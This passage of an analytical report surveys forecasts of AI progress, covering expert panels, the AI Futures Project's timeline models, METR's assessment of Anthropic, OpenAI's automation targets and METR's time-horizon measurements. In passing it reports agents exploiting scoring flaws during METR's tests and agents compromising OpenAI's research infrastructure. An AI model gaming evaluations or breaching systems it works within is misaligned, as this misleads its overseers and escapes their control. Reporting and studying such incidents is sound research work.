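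*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of even odds for high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, based on a survey from 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts, using a different sample and definition, reported 2061 in its 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Its date for full automation of labor went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116. Between the last two surveys, the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second moved 48 years earlier. Both dates changed more in that one year of visible progress, which included the release of ChatGPT, than in the previous six years.

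The 2023 results are now dated. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its panel to run for three years. The panel includes experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025 were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

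The most relevant wave is the eighth, from April and May 2026, which included questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

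The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that before 2100 most panelists would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the estimates by the 80 percent chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, reaching 50 percent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

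AGI could meet this definition without displacing anyone. If a professional costs $80 an hour, a system that costs $400 for the same work still qualifies, though few employers would switch unless it were much faster or better. The system could also be worse than people at a tenth of the tasks in every office job, and if those tasks are essential, employers would still need a person to do them. "Commercially available" means that firms can buy the system, but they might use it only under supervision.

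High-level machine intelligence is a harder milestone than AGI in this sense, because it covers physical tasks, has no 10 percent allowance and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave it an earlier date, 2047, than the panel's experts gave AGI in 2026. The difference doesn't show that expectations slipped by three years, because many of the panel's experts are economists or policy researchers, and their date depends on when a majority of the panel will agree. Comparing headline years across surveys can therefore suggest a trend even when no group of forecasters has changed its forecast.

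The panel expects much faster progress in software. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would achieve an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. The experts therefore expect about two decades between an agent that can usually finish a day's programming and one that meets the AGI definition. This gap is understandable because METR's self-contained programming tasks are much narrower than the full range of office work.

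The software forecasts already look too late. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Even at the early-2025 pace of doubling every seven months, the horizon would pass eight hours around March 2027. Progress would have to slow considerably for the experts' median forecast of 2030 to be right.

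In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the report on the panel's first waves, the median expert expected AI to assist 18 percent of US work hours by 2030. Assisted hours are hours a person works, so the forecast doesn't measure autonomy. Full autonomy could even lower the figure. Suppose a firm's staff work 400 hours a week and use AI in 72 of them, which is 18 percent. If agents take over those 72 hours completely, the staff work the other 328 hours without AI, and the assisted share falls to zero.

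Later waves are useful mainly for showing what experts expect to happen around the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. It describes a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction could delay use even if the system worked well.

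The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of economic growth from the tenth wave of its survey, in June and July 2026. If progress to 2030 is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, compared with about 2 percent a year over the past two decades. That would be a large increase, but a modest one for a world that has had machines as good as the best humans for twenty years. The experts seem to expect something other than AI's abilities, such as slow adoption or scarce resources, to limit output. They were unsure, and gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10 percent.

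### A misread question

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* stated that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead predicted what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the state of AI. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the mistake, and a writer known as titotal publicly explained it in detail. The institute then corrected the post and the full report, which now state that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

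Two experts could both answer 23 percent while holding very different beliefs. One might be sure that progress will be moderate, but expect 23 percent of panelists to call it rapid anyway. The other might see a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that every panelist calls it rapid, and a 77 percent chance that none does.

The AGI question in the eighth wave also relies on panelists' future opinions, but the institute asked for the probability that more than half would agree. The 80 percent is therefore a probability, but of agreement among the panel rather than of AGI itself. If panelists are slow to recognise AGI, or keep raising their standards, they will agree that it exists only some time after it arrives.

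### Who answers

Only about 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, which could have skewed the results considerably if people with particular views were much more likely to reply. To reduce this risk, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach, paid respondents and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. It then compared respondents with non-respondents. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84 percent as likely as average to answer, and they tended to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a fully representative sample would have given a somewhat earlier date.

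A more serious problem is that AI researchers may lack forecasting skill and expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's progress, as Grace and colleagues caution. Those factors matter especially for deployment without human involvement, which depends on insurers, courts and customers as well as on software. A computer scientist may know whether an agent can process a mortgage application but not whether a bank would let it approve one.

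The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel deals with this partly by including economists, people from industry and policy researchers. But no profession has much experience of predicting when organisations will stop supervising AI. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, although on other subjects, and their forecasts are close to the experts' on most of the panel's questions.

### How quickly the answers age

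In the survey's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, panelists predicted the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

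The forecasting error is smaller than it sounds, because the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three. But the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Mythos result a few months later fits this pattern.

Forecasts about AI have erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that the combined forecast in a separate exercise for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Those participants were predicting less than a year ahead, and people who choose to enter such a contest may follow AI more closely than most.

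It is unclear how much people should revise their forecasts for human-level AI when a benchmark forecast turns out to be wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. However, someone who thinks benchmarks measure little of what matters can expect scores to rise quickly and still put human-level AI decades away. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades on roughly these grounds. People with this view have little reason to change their timelines when a score surprises them.

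The panel surveys the same forecasters repeatedly, so it can show whether they change their minds. In the eighth wave, 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast from nine months earlier about AI's importance in 2040. They used a ten-level scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, even though AI capabilities had advanced quickly in the meantime.

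This suggests that the panel's dates for specific software abilities are probably too late. The same correction does not apply to dates for unattended use, which also depend on people's choices.

### The question that surveys seldom ask

In its fourth wave, the panel addressed work with almost no people indirectly, by predicting when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave even odds by the end of 2032, the median superforecaster by the end of 2033, and the median member of the public by the end of 2031. All three groups gave a 5 percent chance by the end of 2027. Such companies would have to automate nearly everything or hire outside contractors to do it. Their employees could still review each important decision by reading summaries.

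In 2022, Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked technology experts whether, by 2035, the designers of AI systems would let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that affect their lives. Of the 540 who responded, 56 percent said no and 44 percent said yes. The respondents were not a random sample, so the results describe only their own opinions. The question was also about control, which is different from involvement. A clerk who must approve 400 decisions an hour is involved in all of them but controls very few, and a shop owner who sets strict limits on an agent and then goes on holiday may have a good deal of control without being involved.

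Few surveys ask directly when AI will work without human involvement, partly because it would be hard to tell later which forecasts were right. Benchmark scores and company valuations are public, but no official statistic counts the work that AI does without review. Suppose a survey asked when half of all software fixes at large US firms would reach customers without anyone checking them. To settle the answer, the organisers would need access to the firms' internal records. They would also have to decide whether a glance at a summary counts as a check, and find out whether anyone sampled the fixes later.

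Questions about feasibility avoid these difficulties by leaving out employers' decisions, so respondents can concentrate on the technology, which AI researchers know best. But predicting when AI will be used unattended also requires an estimate of how long people will keep supervising systems that no longer need it. Two experts who expect capable agents in 2030 would give the same feasibility date, even if one expects firms to let them work unsupervised immediately and the other expects a ten-year delay.

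## Model-based forecasts and company targets

Some forecasters calculate a date from measured trends in AI instead of asking a panel for one. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, has such a model online that lets anyone change the assumptions and see how the dates change. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI taking over coding early in 2027 and becoming far more capable than people by the end of that year.

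A model-based forecast needs a precisely defined milestone. One is the automated coder, an AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Another is the superhuman AI researcher, an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Both definitions compare AI alone with people alone, so they are versions of what Cotra calls parity. Suppose a company's engineers can write one program a week without AI, the AI can write two without the engineers, and together they can write ten. The company has an automated coder, but laying off the engineers would reduce its output by 80 percent. Reaching either milestone therefore doesn't mean a company would want to work without people.

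### From a trend to a date

The model tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with improvements in algorithms. If a new AI is trained with twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need and how soon the leading company will have it. The first estimate is harder because nobody has built an automated coder.

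Their original method relied on METR's time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the values that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, was using in April. Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80 percent horizon of about one year, or roughly 2,000 working hours, and that horizons were doubling every four months. The longest 80 percent horizon that month was 1.5 hours. At that rate, reaching 2,000 hours would take about 10.4 doublings, or three and a half years, until late 2029. Kokotajlo's median was earlier, in mid 2028, because the model allows later doublings to come faster.

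The doubling time affects this calculation more than the required horizon does. Requiring a three-year instead of a one-year horizon adds about six months, while slowing the doubling time from 4 months to 5.5 adds about sixteen.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much the doublings will speed up, which can greatly change the forecast date.

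They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they apply the doubling time to the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so his estimates imply an automated coder in May 2028.

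The current uplift is surprisingly uncertain for something that already exists. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers and changes only this one.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Where the number comes from | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Bottom of the range in METR's experiment | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | Top of the range in METR's experiment | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
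| 4 | Average in an Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR (2026) considers its experimental results unreliable and probably too low, because more and more developers refused to take part in a study that would make them work without AI. The staff survey's results may be too high. When METR surveyed people about their use of AI tools in 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

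The third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the methods differ only in how they set the effective compute that an automated coder needs, so their agreement is no evidence that the rest of the model is right.

### The 2026 revisions

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029. In April he moved it to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. METR had published an improved time-horizon measure, and new models had continued the fast trend of the previous two years. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

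The August update described the forecasts as only slightly shorter, though Kokotajlo's median had moved to November 2027. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allowed.

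Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years in under eight months. Other forecasters using a similar approach got much later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Project's model and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research and development is late 2032.

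### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The next revision came in November, mainly because of an investigation at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. METR staff worked there from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

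The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

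METR guessed, without decisive evidence, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably helped in late 2025. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

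In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment for the work but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

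METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, and researchers at Anthropic described only "signs of life". So Anthropic may have doubled its pace while its researchers were still essential.

### How a doubling could mean a tenfold speed-up

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Suppose growing compute and better algorithms each used to contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and the overall pace doubles, the contribution of algorithms has to triple, from half the original pace to one and a half times it.

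Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power to test ideas. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine. Because good ideas then become harder to find, sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour, so Cotra roughly estimates the current speed-up at ten. Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as twelve in informal polls, but METR put little weight on these because staff had answered without much thought.

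Cotra compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. The comparison still includes a human researcher, so the figure does not measure what the AI could do alone.

### The November forecasts

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. That increase of 0.7 is roughly 80 percent of the 0.9 increase in METR's central estimate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three versions, had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect this large by November.

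All the project's forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027. The table shows the main calculations they considered.

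| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid 2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each index point | July to December 2027 |
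| Keep only the model runs in which AI's effect reaches 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of these five methods rely on data from the same company, so they are not independent confirmations. The last method discards nearly all of the model's runs and keeps only the rare ones that match METR's estimate. This is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if the estimate is right, but it keeps the wrong runs if the estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and had not established why their model had been so far off.

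The low end of METR's range would have been much less surprising. If progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain, AI alone produces a speed-up of about 1.24 times. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thought people should have expected the higher figure, because the companies had been describing such an acceleration for some time, but conceded that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

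### How the AI 2027 scenario has fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. Progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65 percent of the forecast pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75 percent in July 2026 as more data came in, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

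At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a year of its developments takes about 18 months. If that pace is measured from April 2025, when the project published the scenario, the events it places between January and December 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid 2029. At 75 percent, they would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. In February the forecasters expected a somewhat later period, mid 2028 to mid 2030, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

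The single percentage is an average of results that varied a good deal. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, by mid 2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged across categories of prediction, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent.

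In February, AI's effect on the speed of research was one of the measures that were behind the scenario. By November, it was five months ahead, as Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate. The scenario's record is therefore fairly good on the direction of events and mixed on their timing. These measures all concern AI companies and their models, so they don't show how well the group can predict when other employers will stop supervising AI.

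### Cotra's dates for research and production

Cotra gives separate dates for AI research and AI production. Production covers everything physical that AI depends on, including chips, the factories that make them, the machines in those factories, and power plants. In April 2026, Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, or roughly 2028, and thought parity could follow a couple of years later, in roughly 2030.

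Research can reach these milestones sooner than production because most of it takes place on computers, where an agent can write code, start an experiment and read the result. Production also needs people or robots to build factories, repair machines and move materials, and a new factory takes years to build however quickly it is designed. An AI company could therefore have no human researchers and still depend on thousands of technicians and construction workers.

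In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra said self-sufficient AI was "more likely than not within 10 years" and called it a fairly late milestone. Cotra also suggested weaker versions of the milestone, based on how many people a population of AIs would need and whether those people would need expertise or could simply follow the AIs' directions. A technician who replaces a part on an AI's instructions is doing necessary work without supervising the AI, so AI could run without human oversight well before it could run without human labour.

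The April dates came before METR's assessment. In November, Cotra called it the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, and said that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

### OpenAI's targets

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two targets for the company: an AI with the research skills of an intern by September 2026, and by 2028 a "legitimate AI researcher" that could handle whole research projects autonomously (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

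OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the first target "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed at least one intervention. The intern is a real advance in what people can delegate, but OpenAI's definition still includes human direction.

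OpenAI's second target is now an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it intends this system to work "under human supervision". The company says its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

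In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written in *Built for broad benefit* that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that doing so would be unfulfilling and dangerous (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They expected people's long-term role to include "deciding what is worth doing". They thought AI might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, "in tandem with our own researchers".

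The Decoder found this much more cautious than the language of October 2025, and could not tell whether the reason for the change was technical or social. In the June post, OpenAI describes what it wants, which is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do. Someone could believe that AI will soon be able to do all of OpenAI's research and still want people to direct it. A company could also abandon that preference under pressure from competitors.

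The forecasters' condition about a deliberate slowdown has some basis in recent events. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP assessed their case and found support for the claim of rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far that would accelerate AI. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki was calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

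### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and the adoption of those applications. Each has its own pace, and adoption can only go as fast as people, organisations and laws change. *What will be left for us to work on?* applies a similar distinction to coding agents.

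Their historical example is electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned whole factories around electric power, which also meant reorganising the work and retraining the workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain in control, and controlling AI to become a growing share of human work. People can do this without approving every action, by setting limits in advance, monitoring systems and auditing their results. They think firms have a commercial reason to keep this control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. That reason weakens as error rates fall, as the arithmetic of review implies, but organisations change slowly regardless of error rates.

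The disagreement with the AI Futures Project is partly about whether better AI can speed up its own adoption. A superhuman AI researcher might quickly produce agents that are more reliable and learn a firm's procedures on their own, which would spare the firm much of the work of adapting to them. It could not so easily shorten a regulator's consultation or a hospital's clinical trial. Coding tools have spread fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. But software firms were unusually ready for such tools, because their work was already digital and they had automated tests to catch many of the mistakes.

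### What the milestones leave out

The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher are defined by what a leading AI company would prefer. Unlike most employers, such a company can use its strongest models before anyone else, has staff who know how those models fail, and can afford to run them heavily. By August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year.

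If an automated coder arrives at Anthropic in late 2027, a regional bank would still have to wait until it could buy the system at a reasonable price, then connect it to decades-old software and find out how often it makes mistakes there. A failed experiment at an AI company usually wastes some computing time, but a faulty change to the bank's payment system could leave customers unable to pay their rent. The bank therefore needs much stronger evidence of reliability before it stops reviewing changes, and its regulator may want people to review them anyway.

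The delay might be short for the bank's internal reports and long for its payment system, so a single date for the automated coder can't give the dates for both. Of the three quantities that the AI Futures Project extrapolates, only revenue reflects what ordinary customers do, and revenue doesn't show whether anyone checks an agent's work, because the customer pays the same either way.

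## Tests of AI agents working alone

Forecasts based on time horizons are only as reliable as the tests behind them. In these tests, an agent works on a task without human intervention and submits the result for scoring. Software scores most of METR's tasks, but freelance projects and research questions need human judges, and agents have been much less successful on that kind of work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

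METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as possible, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

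Each agent then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. It may make mistakes as long as it fixes them before the end. Afterwards, software and staff look for runs in which the agent may have exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Several people examine the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary, so even a test of agents working alone needs people to establish which successes are real.

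METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*).

Here *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *k* measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of *h*/4^(1/*k*).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's 50 percent horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 percent horizon as 25 minutes. Cutting the failure rate from one in two to one in five would therefore require tasks about 5.5 times shorter. The two points imply that *k* is about 0.8, which puts the 90 percent horizon at about nine minutes.

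Models differ in how much their time horizons shrink when they must succeed more often. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous systems, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, a 50 percent horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 20 minutes. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 2.5 times as long, but its 80 percent horizon was only a quarter longer, so someone who needed an agent to be right four times in five would have seen little improvement. This pair may be unusual, because METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates over many models.

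METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If one task in fifty were impossible because of a mistake in its files, even a perfect agent would score only 98 percent.

### Wide error bars

METR says the uncertainty in a horizon has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and that it grows when a model can do nearly all the tasks in the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table gives four of the results, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

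| Model | 50% horizon, 170 tasks | 50% horizon, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| o3 | 1.6 hours (0.8 to 2.8) | 2.0 hours (1.2 to 3.4) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by more than an hour although the model was the same. Most of the changes came from the new tasks and from chance. Older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

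Long tasks are the main difficulty in these tests. The enlarged task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra.

The shape of the curve can also mislead. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours. Its 50 percent horizon was still only 59 minutes, because its failures on every task between two and four hours pulled the whole curve down. The post criticizes drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 samples.

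The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent when the analysis included people's failed attempts, because when most people fail a task, the times of the few who finish it understate its difficulty. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor does the same to every horizon, so the doubling time stays the same. But if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

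Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes lies in this range, where a small change in the success rate could move the horizon a long way.

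### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on an expanded set of tasks, some far longer than before and some more open-ended. Where a computer can check the answer, the length of tasks that AI can finish was still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this length doubled about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that figure is for a 50 percent success rate, like most of METR's headline figures, the model still fails half the time on tasks of that length.

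In January, Cotra had given only a 20 percent chance that any model's horizon would exceed 40 hours, about a working week, by the end of the year. But the doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, fell between two figures METR had already calculated in January: 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024.

The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. In one, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In another, they designed new tests of AI, which METR's staff rated. METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and Faisal summarises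 the result as no model clearing the bar. METR's rating is a little more favourable than either account, but people may still choose not to use a design that only just passes.

One explanation for the gap is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best when a computer can recognise success immediately. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, but a new research direction may take a year to prove worthwhile, and even then people may disagree about it. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, so there is no doubling time for judgement to compare with the one for software.

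Critics argue that tests with automatic scoring make AI look more capable than it is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and that AI companies' own records show much shorter time horizons. METR partly agrees. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its later work found that they scored substantially lower when judged on the whole result instead of by automatic checks. METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

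### When workers judge the results

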